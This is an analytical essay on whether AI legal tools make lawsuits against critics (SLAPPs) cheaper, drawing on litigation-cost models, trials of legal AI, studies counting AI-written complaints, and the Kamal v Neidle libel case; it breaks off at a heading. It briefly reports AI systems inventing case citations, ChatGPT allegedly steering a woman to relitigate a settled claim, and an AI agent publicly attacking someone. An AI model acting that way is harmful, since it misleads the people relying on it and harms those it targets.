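Economists long found it puzzling that a threat to sue could work when the suit would cost the plaintiff more than it could win, because the defendant should see that the plaintiff will not go through with it. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk 1996) explains that such a threat can work because each side pays for a suit in stages. Suppose the plaintiff expects to win $70 and each side would have to spend $100. If the whole $100 were due at once, the plaintiff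 would walk away. But if it is due in two steps of $50, a plaintiff who has completed the first step need spend only $50 more for an expected $70, so the threat to finish is credible. At that point, the plaintiff would gain $20 by continuing and the defendant would lose $120, so they might settle at $70, halfway between the two. A plaintiff who foresees that settlement will spend the first $50 as well.

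In a companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk showed that splitting the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt. In his model, both sides know the same amount about the case. Klement found that if the defendant knows more about whether the claim is sound, a plaintiff facing large enough total costs will not sue, however finely the costs are divided. An AI drafting tool helps the plaintiff by breaking the work into very cheap steps and lowering the total cost.

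Paying in advance has a similar effect. In an economic analysis of nuisance suits, Rasmusen describes a plaintiff who pays a lawyer a flat salary. Another motion costs this plaintiff nothing extra, so the threat to file it is believable, but only if the lawyer has no other useful work to do. An AI subscription comes closer to meeting that condition than a salaried lawyer does, because using the tool for one more motion seldom takes it away from other work.

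This may explain some of what Minh Vu's team at Seyfarth Shaw has seen. Vu told Strom that plaintiffs' lawyers used to choose cases they could win and motions that would work, while opponents using AI did not worry about cost or time. A defendant cannot expect such an opponent to run out of money. The threat is weaker once the case reaches a deposition or trial, where the plaintiff has to appear and answer questions.

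### Faster work on both sides

Experiments suggest that AI speeds up legal work for both plaintiffs and defendants. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked consistently faster, by 12% to 32% according to Thompson's summary, but their analysis was only slightly better.

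Later tools helped more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave students either Vincent AI, a tool that bases its answers on legal sources, or an early OpenAI reasoning model. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. If that means work done per hour, the same work would take 33% to 57% less time. The tools did especially well at drafting persuasive letters, which a plaintiff needs at the start of a dispute, and at analysing complaints, which is the first step in a defence.

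Other trials tested AI on the kind of reading that takes up much of a defence lawyer's time. *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), an experiment with 206 law students, found that AI highlighting of passages in a complaint cut the time a task took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries made no difference. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks requests for default judgment and cites the page that supports each answer. The 66 law students in their study were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate with it.

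How people use the tools matters too. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, found that access to a language model alone did not improve law students' exam performance. About ten minutes of training raised the share who used it from 26% to 41%, and students with training scored about a third of a letter grade higher than those with access alone. In another trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, AI improved students' synthesis of legal sources by 50% to 70%, but students sometimes made their own strong memos worse when revising them with AI.

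These trials give no clear reason to think that AI is better at attacking than at defending. But the two sides may need different levels of accuracy. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 413 research questions written by legal experts, and the best agent answered 42.9% entirely correctly. The researchers warn that one missing or outdated authority can make an answer unusable. Such errors are a serious problem for a critic who has to win. A plaintiff who only wants to run up the critic's legal bill can tolerate many more mistakes, and a false citation may even help, since someone has to look it up.

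This advantage may not last. The best score on the same benchmark had reached 55% by October 2026, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). On another benchmark, which counts a legal task as done only if the agent meets every requirement, the top score rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. Software with access to a legal database should also be good at checking whether a cited case exists.

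### Who gets the savings

A critic who hires a lawyer benefits from faster work only if the bill falls. Zhang and colleagues report that the hundred highest-earning American law firms raised their rates by about 9% in 2025, while the hours billed by fifty of them rose by 0.1%. In their model, AI can raise prices at expensive firms. As cheaper firms improve, the clients who care most about price move to them, and those who stay accept higher rates. They acknowledge that average rates could also have risen only because the firms kept more of the expensive work.

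Judges have not assumed that AI makes lawyers cheaper. *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) describes a case in which a US federal appeals court heard an argument in October 2026 that the winning side's fees should have been lower because its lawyers had used AI. The court rejected the argument for lack of evidence. Earlier in the year, a judge in the English Patents Court declined to treat expected savings from AI as a reason to cut a party's budget for disclosing documents.

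Searchable digital files could have made discovery cheaper, but litigators used the growing mass of documents to drive up their opponents' costs, and total costs stayed high, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Lawyers who use AI to save time on one motion may likewise spend that time writing another. AI speeds up individual tasks, but cases as a whole have not become quicker, according to Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026).

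People save far more when they do without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues model a person who can hire a lawyer, sue alone or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and spends effort worth $3,000 on drafting. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and about $23,000. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $600, that range widens to between $2,000 and about $31,000. The added claims come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer or not sued. The lower chance of winning is a drawback for most of these people, but not for a plaintiff who only wants the critic to face legal bills.

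People who sue without a lawyer also lose someone who might have advised them against it. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that legal merit may count for less in the decision to file as complaints become cheaper to produce. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) stresses the benefit of the same change, arguing that most people never pursue their valid claims and that AI might let many more of them do so.

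A defendant can go without a lawyer too. Lee describes two tenants in their seventies whose housing association had obtained an order to evict them. They could not get legal aid or afford advice, so they borrowed £1,488 from a relative for a year's subscription to an AI legal research tool. They used it to find authorities and prepare their submissions, and won their appeal. In November 2026 the High Court let them recover the cost of the subscription. The case is encouraging for critics, but the appeal depended on a few words in a tenancy agreement. A libel defendant often has to prove what happened, with witnesses and documents, and may face large damages after a mistake.

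### What AI does not make cheap

Some costs of suing have little to do with drafting, such as the court fee and the cost of getting the papers delivered to each defendant. The fee is small compared with the cost of a defence. Dupré's *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts* describes a Florida couple who paid a few hundred dollars to file a suit, about as much as they owed their homeowners' association. But such fees would add up to tens of thousands of dollars across a hundred suits.

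In US federal courts, somebody also has to sign each filing, certifying that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Judges can penalise a false certification. Mohamed and Curran (2026) note in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* that the rule also binds people without lawyers. A company generally needs a lawyer to sign for it, and a careful lawyer will want to read each of twenty complaints before signing.

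In small English claims, the remaining costs can be very low. The freelancer who won with Garfield AI paid less than $1,000, according to *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026). Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that the software prepared the witness statements, the disclosure of documents and the bundles of papers for trial. But the client still needed a barrister for the hearing, and witnesses must give evidence themselves.

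The target has burdens of this kind too. AI can draft an answer to a complaint, but Shereen Siewert would still have had to hand over her private messages and worry about her home. Courts seldom pay people much for such trouble. The High Court substantially reduced the two tenants' claim for their own time, even though they had won. If drafting became free for both sides, a plaintiff would still pay a few hundred dollars in fees for a simple suit, and the target would still lose weeks of work and sleep. The plaintiff would therefore have the advantage, at least until the case reached a deposition.

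Fear of more filings can also keep people quiet. Most of the lawyers and paralegals who described AI-assisted opponents to Dupré asked to remain anonymous, some because they did not want to provoke further legal action.

### What the defence has paid so far

The insurer Nippon Life puts its legal fees at $300,000 in a dispute with one woman who used ChatGPT. She had settled a disability claim with the company. According to Nippon, ChatGPT's advice then led her to dismiss her lawyer and bring a new suit over the same claim. Nippon gave the figure in a complaint it filed against OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI told Reuters that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

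Strom reports that in the case over single-character web addresses, Arnold & Porter sought over $210,000 in fees for checking fake citations and answering bad-faith filings. The judge awarded $66,000, a little under a third of that, so *r* was about 0.3 even for a defendant that won and had proof of misconduct. The plaintiff says he is training five other people to use AI to sue the same companies, and the judge noted that at least two more plaintiffs had sued one of those companies since the plaintiff threatened further suits.

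Costs have grown by a larger factor in smaller disputes. One lawyer told Dupré that a case that would once have cost the client about $2,000 had cost more than $20,000, because the other side kept filing AI-generated motions. Another described a rise from about $5,000 to more than $70,000. The Florida couple filed as many as twelve documents in a day.

Those cases are probably far from typical, since Dupré was writing about absurd lawsuits and the lawyers told her about their worst ones. Kristin White, who defends employers at the firm Fisher Phillips, told Strom that employment cases against people without lawyers, most of whom she suspects of using AI, can cost only about 10% to 15% more to defend than usual. Her estimate is a better guide to the average because it covers more ordinary cases. In the property company's case, a 15% rise in the defence bill would silence 57.5% of critics instead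 of half and raise the profit on each suit from $10,000 to $13,000.

The second premise therefore holds best where an individual sues without a lawyer and the target hires one. The plaintiff's costs can fall to the price of a subscription and a court fee, while the target's bill stays the same or rises. The premise is weaker for a company that sues through a law firm, because both sides' lawyers can use much the same tools and neither client can be sure of a lower bill. Companies with salaried lawyers are better placed to keep the savings. None of the defendants whose bills are cited here was sued over criticism, and most could probably pay more easily than a local newspaper.

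### Sharing the cost of a defence

Critics can also lower *d* by sharing defense costs. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a defendant who faces 1,000 nuisance suits about related facts. Preparing the common evidence costs $20,000, or $20 a suit, and each suit needs another $50 of separate work. The defendant can therefore fight each suit for $70, and plaintiffs who would have to spend more than that to file won't sue.

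The property company's twenty critics could similarly share one lawyer. If $30,000 of each critic's $50,000 bill is for research into the company that all of them could use, sharing it would cut each bill to $21,500, and only 21.5% would give in. The company would then spend $10,000 on each suit for an expected gain of $8,600, so it would do better not to sue, even if the defence didn't use AI. Sharing works less well if one critic has written about unpaid taxes and another about damp flats, because a libel defence depends on the particular words.

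A defence fund such as Media Defence's can pay most of a critic's legal bill, but it has to cover as many suits as the plaintiff can bring. With $1 million for suits like those in the table, a plaintiff could bring 33 before AI and 142 after it. A fund with $1 million could defend 20 critics, or 50 if AI also lowered its costs.

An insurance policy that left the critic to pay the first $10,000 would, in the same example, reduce the share who give in to 10% and make the suits unprofitable. But a critic sued four times might have to pay that sum four times, and repeated claims may make the next policy more expensive or impossible to get. The insurer also pays *d* but gets nothing from *W*, so if the plaintiff will drop the suit in return for a deleted article, the insurer saves money by agreeing. Milner noticed that insurers press their clients to settle, and this may be why.

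An insurer that expects to face the same plaintiffs again has a reason to fight. Mohamed and Curran, who defend businesses against self-represented claimants, advise against paying weak claims just to be rid of them, because that encourages repeat and copycat filings. Rosenberg and Shavell note that a defendant who expects many nuisance suits may fight one at a loss to earn a reputation for toughness. A fund or an insurer can build that reputation over many cases, but a resident who spoke once at a planning meeting would bear the whole cost of fighting and probably never need the reputation.

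## How many court filings are now written with AI

Cheaper drafting matters to critics only if people use it to sue. American researchers have measured how many complaints contain AI-written text and how much the number of complaints has grown since 2022. The third premise, that AI is already adding to court filings, depends on a link between these two measurements. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a complaint she would have filed anyway adds nothing to the total. Someone who learns from a chatbot that he has a case and writes the complaint himself adds a lawsuit that contains no AI-written text.

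### More plaintiffs without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back two decades, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass product-liability claims. Until 2022, at least one party represented themselves in about 11% of cases. That share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025. The number of such cases had averaged 23,210 a year, then rose to 27,370, 31,478 and 41,490 in the next three years. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers hardly changed.

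Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Suits by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. There is no sign that AI has led more defendants in the federal courts to do without a lawyer, though it can help people who have been sued, as it helped the two English tenants who won their appeal.

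*The New Pro Se*, a paper by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers about 2.8 million federal filings since late 2007. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers was 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 16.94% after it. The later figure is similar to Shah and Levy's but not directly comparable, because it is an average over almost three years. By the last quarter, the share had reached 22.3%. In a second government dataset that Shah and Levy used, the share was about 14% before AI and 19.9% in 2025. The level depends on which records researchers use and which cases they leave out, but all of these series turn upwards after 2022.

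Cohen-Sasson also tested whether the share jumped or began to climb faster when ChatGPT came out. There was no statistically significant jump, but the rate of increase rose from 0.08 percentage points a year to about 3. By the end of the period, the share was about eight points higher than if the old trend had continued.

### More paper in each case

The press has reported the rise in docket entries found in Shah and Levy's paper as either 64% or 158%. A docket entry is a line in the court's record of a case, such as a motion, a response, a judge's order or a notice of a hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million of them to cases in 54 of the 94 federal districts. Both percentages are increases over the pre-AI average in the total number of entries per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases. The 64% is the average increase from the end of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025,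 and the 158% is the increase for that last quarter alone.

Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the 158% rise in total entries came from an increase in the number of cases. The count includes the judge's orders and the defendant's own filings, so a defendant does not necessarily have 38% more to answer. Entries per case also rose by 23% when both sides had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. The time self-represented cases took to finish did not change noticeably.

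The increase in entries per self-represented case came almost entirely from types of suit in which many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights and housing. In fields where most people hire a lawyer, such as patents and insurance, the number stayed at about 19.

### Detecting AI in a complaint

To find out whether AI wrote any of these complaints, Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 of them, all by people without lawyers and all filed between late 2017 and September 2025. They came from two groups of cases with especially large increases in self-representation: civil rights and a mixed group called "other statutory". The method scores each complaint on three features that earlier research had associated with AI text:

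- sentences of more even length
- more of the words that language models overuse
- a more varied vocabulary

The method flags a complaint whose average rank on these features is above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of earlier complaints that the method also flagged. That left 13.9% of free-form complaints written after ChatGPT's release, and 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. Stricter and looser thresholds gave between 10.3% and 15.4% for the free-form complaints. The share with high scores on all three features rose from 2.1% to 8.3%, which would be unlikely if the features had changed for unrelated reasons.

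The subtraction corrects the total but doesn't identify which complaints were wrongly flagged. The flagged group that Cohen-Sasson compares with the rest therefore includes some complaints that people wrote without AI, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are.

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 from before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 2026 figure is based on 36 flagged complaints out of 200, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 13% to 24%. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers, and it has too few by people without lawyers because it comes from a public archive supplied mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

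Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the main evidence for Pangram's accuracy did not come from legal text. It adds that detectors can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and can miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 old complaints, which largely resolves the concern about false alarms on legal prose. That test does not measure how much AI text Pangram misses, which researchers can learn only by testing it on filings they know involved AI.

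### Fabricated citations as a test set

Language models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist, and a filing with several invented cases is hard to explain in any other way. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists court cases involving such material. It held 486 cases in October 2025, according to Cronkite News (2025), and 1,455 by 18 May 2026. Stanford law professor Dan Ho later put the number of court cases with invented facts, cases or laws at over 1,700, in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

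Growth on this scale partly reflects how recent the problem is. When the database listed 712 decisions, about 90% dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The growth may also reflect more judges checking citations. Charlotin says the database does not try to track all fake citations, let alone all use of AI in court. A filing with accurate citations would not appear in it, even if AI wrote all of the text. The count could fall while AI use rises, if newer tools make fewer mistakes.

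Lawyers are also part of the problem. Of the 324 American cases recorded by October 2025, Cronkite News attributes 189 to people representing themselves and 128 to lawyers. But 324 cases over several years is a small number compared with the 41,490 cases that people without lawyers brought or defended in the federal courts in one year.

The database is more useful as a source of examples. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes *Detection Objection*, a study published in November 2026 that used the database to measure AI in complaints from four state courts. The researchers had found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives a detector less evidence to work with, and the makers of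 commercial detectors may not have trained them on it. If most complaints get similar scores, a small change in the cut-off can change the result for a large share of them.

The researchers calibrated the detectors on filings from Charlotin's database and a set of comparison filings to learn what scores to expect. They used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had identified fake citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

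A simple version of such a calibration, with invented numbers, shows why it helps. Suppose that a detector flags 80% of filings known to involve AI and 5% of filings from before ChatGPT. If it flags 35% of a new batch, and *s* is the share of the batch that involved AI, then

0.80*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.35

so *s* is 40%. A looser setting would flag more of the new batch, but it would also flag more of the known filings, and the answer should stay about the same. The Stanford method similarly estimates how many filings look more like those with fabricated citations than like those written before ChatGPT.

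By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints drafted with AI help rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection. Among people representing themselves in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News. Among lawyers, it was about a third.

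The study has weaknesses too. People who submit invented cases are unusually careless with AI, so the method may miss people who edit their AI drafts thoroughly. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. Santa Clara County is also the centre of Silicon Valley, where people probably took up AI earlier than in most places.

The three studies give very different percentages, but they looked at different complaints in different years.

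| Study | Complaints examined | Period | Estimated share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Pro Se* | Federal, free-form, no lawyer, two groups of cases | December 2022 to September 2025 | 13.9% |
| Shah and Levy | Federal, with and without lawyers | Early 2026 | 18% |
| Stanford HAI | Santa Clara County, excluding debt collection | 2026 | Over a third |

The Santa Clara figures also imply that lawyers wrote most of the AI-assisted complaints there. A third of lawyers' complaints and 72% of the others show signs of AI, but the overall share is not much more than a third, so lawyers must file the great majority of complaints. Many people who sue critics, including Cory Tomczyk, use a lawyer, so lawyers' use of AI may matter more to critics than the surge in people suing without one.

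### Did AI cause the extra lawsuits?

Lawyers' use of AI has not visibly increased the number of federal suits. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides has stayed flat while AI text has spread. If AI is adding to filings, the additional filings are coming from people without lawyers.

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so researchers have no comparison group of Americans without it. Shah and Levy say they cannot identify a causal effect, but that the pattern is hard to explain if AI played no part. In all but six states, people without lawyers filed or defended more federal cases in the year to September 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a change in one court's rules or one state's legal aid could not explain the increase.

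The researchers also divided 86 types of case into two groups, according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose steeply in the group where it had already been high and barely moved in the other, which includes patents. They explain this with a model in which people hire a lawyer when a lawyer is worth more to them than the fee. If AI lowers that worth by *a*, the share who go without a lawyer rises by roughly *a* × *f*, where *f* measures how many people were close to undecided about hiring one. More people were close to undecided in the simpler types of case. However, a rise in lawyers' fees or a good free website would have the same effect in this model, so the pattern does not show that AI was the cause.

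Self-represented filings have risen before. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* notes that they grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, and that nobody has shown that AI is producing suits people would not otherwise have filed. But the recent increase is much larger, with the 2025 figure 79% above the earlier average. It also does not appear to result from hardship, since Cohen-Sasson found that the proportion of plaintiffs without lawyers who obtained a court fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

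Researchers have detected too little AI text to explain the whole increase. There were 18,280 more self-represented cases in 2025 than in an average year before AI. If 13.9% of that year's 41,490 cases showed signs of AI, that would be about 5,800, or less than a third of the increase. This estimate is rough because the 13.9% comes from two groups of cases and includes early months when few people used AI. The Santa Clara figure of 72% suggests that simpler methods miss a lot of AI text, and some people will have used a chatbot only for advice. Still, other causes may also have contributed to the increase.

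The third premise is probably true for people suing without lawyers. The best evidence is when their cases increased and by how much, but nobody has a good estimate of how many of the 18,280 extra cases are due to AI.

### What happened to the flagged complaints

AI-flagged complaints look more professional than others but are dismissed more often. Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words in flagged free-form complaints, against 4.4 in unflagged ones from the same period. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. The data cannot show whether AI made the complaints worse or people with weak claims were more likely to use it. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won three of the 47 cases in which the records show a clear judgment for one side. That rate is slightly lower than for unflagged complaints,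 but there are far too few cases to support a conclusion.

Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes across all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and 63% after it, and people without lawyers won outright in fewer than 1%. These results are compatible with Cohen-Sasson's, because flagged complaints are a minority of the total. Settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, mostly because there were more cases. Some defendants may have settled only to avoid the cost of a defence, but the records don't distinguish those settlements from settlements of good claims.

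The prospect of early dismissal hurts a plaintiff who wants to silence a critic more than a low chance of winning does, because a critic who expects the case to be dismissed early has less reason to give in. Almost 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had filed an answer, compared with 39% of the others. Even when a case ends early, the defendant may already have paid a lawyer to write a motion to dismiss.

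### Where suits against critics would appear

None of these studies identifies SLAPPs, and Cohen-Sasson's text sample probably contains few. The sample covers civil rights and other statutory cases, but the federal courts classify libel separately, with assault and slander. A suit over a newspaper article would normally fall outside the sample, though a police misconduct complaint within it might include a libel claim.

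Most libel suits never reach federal court. Libel is a matter of state law, so a federal court will usually hear a libel claim only if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Tomczyk and the Wausau paper were both in Wisconsin and fought their case in the state courts. The Stanford study covers state courts, but its published percentages combine many kinds of civil suit.

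Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the flagged free-form complaints came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. This suggests that a few serial litigants are not producing most of the AI text. The pattern also does not look much like a campaign against critics, in which one company or politician would file repeatedly. But "first-time" means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so someone who had sued ten newspapers for libel in state courts could still count as a first-time filer.

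An organised campaign could also use a different plaintiff for each suit. Shah and Levy describe something similar in Vermont, where federal suits by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the year to September 2024. Nearly all asked the court to make the US immigration service decide a delayed application. Applicants had been sharing instructions online, and one widely circulated Reddit post described drafting the papers with Microsoft's Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to check them. Each applicant had a real grievance, and most were probably suing for the first time, but a politician's supporters could use a similar guide to sue a reporter.

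Counting complaints also understates the number of people under threat. The suits Canan and Pring studied named an average of almost eight defendants. A plaintiff who sues twenty reviewers together adds only one case to the total, and letters that threaten a suit aren't counted at all.

### The data that would help

A direct test would start with defamation complaints filed in state and federal courts over several years before and after 2022. Researchers would record whether each plaintiff had a lawyer, how many people the plaintiff sued and what each defendant had published. They could then use Canan and Pring's conditions, or a broader definition, to separate suits over public criticism from private quarrels. A detector calibrated with the Stanford method could estimate how many complaints involved AI. Ideally, researchers would first run a new check of the detector on old libel complaints,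 because these are worded differently from complaints in other suits.

The federal libel category is convenient to study but small. Shah and Levy list 4,548 assault, libel and slander cases for 2015 to 2022, or about 570 a year, and 44.8% of them involved somebody without a lawyer. (Their appendix calls such counts annual averages, but they fit the paper's other figures only as eight-year totals.) Even if the underlying rate never changed, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 24, so the property company's twenty suits would not stand out. State courts should have many more cases, but researchers would have to collect the complaints from each court separately.

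The full names of litigants and their lawyers would help researchers detect campaigns, such as one plaintiff suing many critics, or many plaintiffs with the same lawyer suing one critic. Shah and Levy had only surnames, which make it hard to distinguish people who share one, but they are working on a fuller source. Near-identical wording in complaints by apparently unrelated people would be only weak evidence of a campaign, because strangers who ask the same chatbot for a libel complaint may get similar text.

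To find out whether the suits worked, researchers would also need to know what happened to the speech. They could check whether the article or review was still online a year later and ask the defendant what the case cost. A case the plaintiff drops after two months looks like a failure in court records, even if the plaintiff dropped it because the critic took the article down.

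## Cases involving critics so far

In 2025 Setu Kamal, a tax barrister, sued a critic for £8 million. During the dispute he sent the critic a letter containing false case references generated by AI, and in 2026 a court ruled that his claim was a SLAPP. His case is the closest known match to the fourth premise, that some plaintiffs are willing and able to use AI against critics. In other cases, technology companies and executives have put legal pressure on critics through human lawyers, and an AI agent has publicly attacked someone without suing.

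### A barrister sues a tax campaigner

Dan Neidle, once head of tax at the law firm Clifford Chance, runs Tax Policy Associates, a nonprofit that investigates tax schemes. On 26 February 2025 he published an article about Arka Wealth, a firm that used TikTok to promote a trust scheme. Arka claimed that the scheme avoided income, corporate, capital gains and inheritance tax. Neidle called this nonsense and warned that users would face large tax bills. Arka had named Kamal as a barrister it worked with. Neidle wrote that judges had repeatedly rejected Kamal's arguments in other tax cases. Kamal said he had neither devised the Arka scheme nor given an opinion on it.

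The judge, Collins Rice (2026), set out the history in *Kamal v Tax Policy Associates*. Kamal first asked for access to Neidle's subscribers. In April he demanded a retraction and compensation, and threatened legal action the same day. He also asked Google and Bing to remove the article from search results, and complained to data protection regulators in Britain and Cyprus. In May he sent a formal letter before action, and within hours made five more demands. One was that Neidle publicly confirm his "sincere belief" that Kamal was the country's leading tax barrister, and another was that Neidle pay 80% of any fees Kamal's clients said they would otherwise have paid him.

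Kamal then sought an injunction to remove some of the wording before any trial. The court office rejected his first three attempts because he had filled in the form wrongly or paid the wrong fee. In August, with a solicitor's help, he got an application before a judge, who dismissed it without a hearing. Kamal had presented the application as "on notice", meaning the other side knew about it, but Neidle found out only when the court sent him the order refusing it.

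In the libel claim that followed, Kamal said the article had cost him a contract worth £1 million a year for eight years. Neidle's lawyers asked to see the contract and received it four days before the hearing. Kamal's fees depended on the turnover of the company that had hired him, and he would have earned £1 million a year only if that turnover exceeded £200 million. The tax authority had put the company on its public list of tax avoidance promoters before Neidle's article appeared, and a court had since wound it up.

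On 11 March 2026 Collins Rice struck out parts of the claim and gave Neidle summary judgment on the rest, because Kamal had no real prospect of defeating a defence of honest opinion. That was enough to end the case, but she also granted Neidle's request to declare the claim a SLAPP under a 2023 statute. According to Legal Futures' *Barrister’s claim against Neidle ruled first statutory SLAPP*, this was the first time a court had done so.

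Bad conduct alone does not meet the statute's test. The claimant must have intended at least some of his behaviour to cause the defendant trouble beyond what properly conducted litigation involves. Collins Rice was willing to put many of Kamal's failures down to his unfamiliarity with libel law, but she found that he had acted intentionally in three respects:

- He applied for the injunction without telling Neidle and without telling the court everything he should have.
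- He inflated the value of his claim to £8 million, and demanded apologies and declarations that no court could order.
- He tried to obtain Neidle's subscriber list and information about his journalistic sources.

She did not think it was a typical SLAPP, in which a rich plaintiff sues a critic who cannot afford to fight. There was no evidence that Kamal was richer than Neidle, and Neidle had at least as much legal expertise. Kamal had no lawyer for most of the dispute, so Neidle did not have to fear paying for Kamal's expensive legal team if he lost. She also accepted that Kamal could reasonably believe his livelihood was at stake.

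### How much of the harm came from AI

Kamal's letter cited three cases to show that Neidle's defence was untenable. According to Good Law Project's *Fake law* (2026), "Aaronson v Channel 4" does not exist. The other two cases were real, but Kamal had summarised one wrongly and given the other the reference number of a case about a mother trying to be reunited with her children in Libya. Neidle asked ChatGPT about the cases and got the same mistakes. Good Law Project's lawyers acted for Neidle, so this is one side's account, but Kamal accepted responsibility for errors in the letter, which he said he had not meant for use in court.

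Collins Rice called the fabricated references "unacceptable", but they were not among the three things that made the claim a SLAPP. They are also absent from the summary of her reasons on costs that Neidle (2026) published in *We defeated an £8m libel claim*. According to that summary, she relied mainly on the £8 million valuation and on Kamal's unsupported accusation that Neidle had acted with malice.

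AI therefore seems to have caused very little of the harm, beyond somebody on Neidle's side having to look up three references. Kamal may have used AI elsewhere in the dispute, but the judge made no finding that he did, and a barrister of twenty years' standing could have written his own letters. In the cost model, *p* was already low because he was representing himself.

The High Court's *Order* (2026) required Kamal to pay all £146,643.88 of Neidle's costs, which he did by 10 April. Neidle says that full recovery is unusual and that his team was exceptionally small, with one junior solicitor, a paralegal and two barristers. He could not count on recovering the money, because his side believed that Kamal had moved assets into offshore trusts, which would have made a costs order hard to enforce. If Neidle had put his chance of recovery at one in two, his expected loss after winning the case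 would have been about £73,000.

The article stayed online, but Kamal's threats stopped other work. Neidle's team had been investigating similar tax schemes, which a source estimated were costing the government £3 billion to £5 billion a year. Neidle told the court that the team put the project on hold after Kamal began threatening legal action, because his response to the first article had been so disproportionate. Their findings were still unpublished when Neidle made his statement. Kamal did not challenge this evidence, and Collins Rice accepted that his conduct had a chilling effect. A researcher who checked only whether the disputed article was still online would have missed this effect.

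Neidle knew enough law to doubt the letter, but a blogger who received three case references from a barrister might well have deleted the post. Neidle thinks it would have been rational for anyone without his training or money to give in. If the post had been deleted, no judge would have seen the invented case. Courts usually discover fabricated citations in documents filed with them, so a threatening letter that makes a critic back down is unlikely to bring the sender any penalty.

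Better AI might also have helped Kamal. He made several procedural mistakes: he used forms wrongly, paid the wrong fee, didn't notify the other side and left essential details out of his claim. A current AI tool could probably have warned him about most of these. Neidle (2026), writing in November, argued that a smart lawyer's claim would not meet the statute's definition of a SLAPP, and said his own case was unusual because the claimant had no lawyer. A more polished claim from Kamal would probably still have lost, because the article was honest opinion, but the judge would have had less reason to call it a SLAPP.

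### American plaintiffs without lawyers

The closest American equivalents would be libel suits by people who represent themselves and use AI, and a rough calculation suggests there should be some. From 2015 to 2022, an average of about 255 federal assault, libel and slander cases a year in Shah and Levy's data involved somebody without a lawyer. If 13.9% of those contained AI-written text, the share Cohen-Sasson found in other kinds of complaint, there would be about 35 a year. This estimate leaves out the state courts, and the number is probably higher by now.

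Most of these suits are probably private quarrels between neighbours, former partners or colleagues. Some may be against people who wrote a review or complained to a school board, but nobody has published a count that separates them. A reporter at a national newspaper can publicise a bad lawsuit, as Neidle did on his own site, but someone who has posted a single review usually can't. The known cases will therefore tend to involve prominent critics, while the suits that AI makes affordable would more often involve obscure ones.

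### OpenAI's subpoenas

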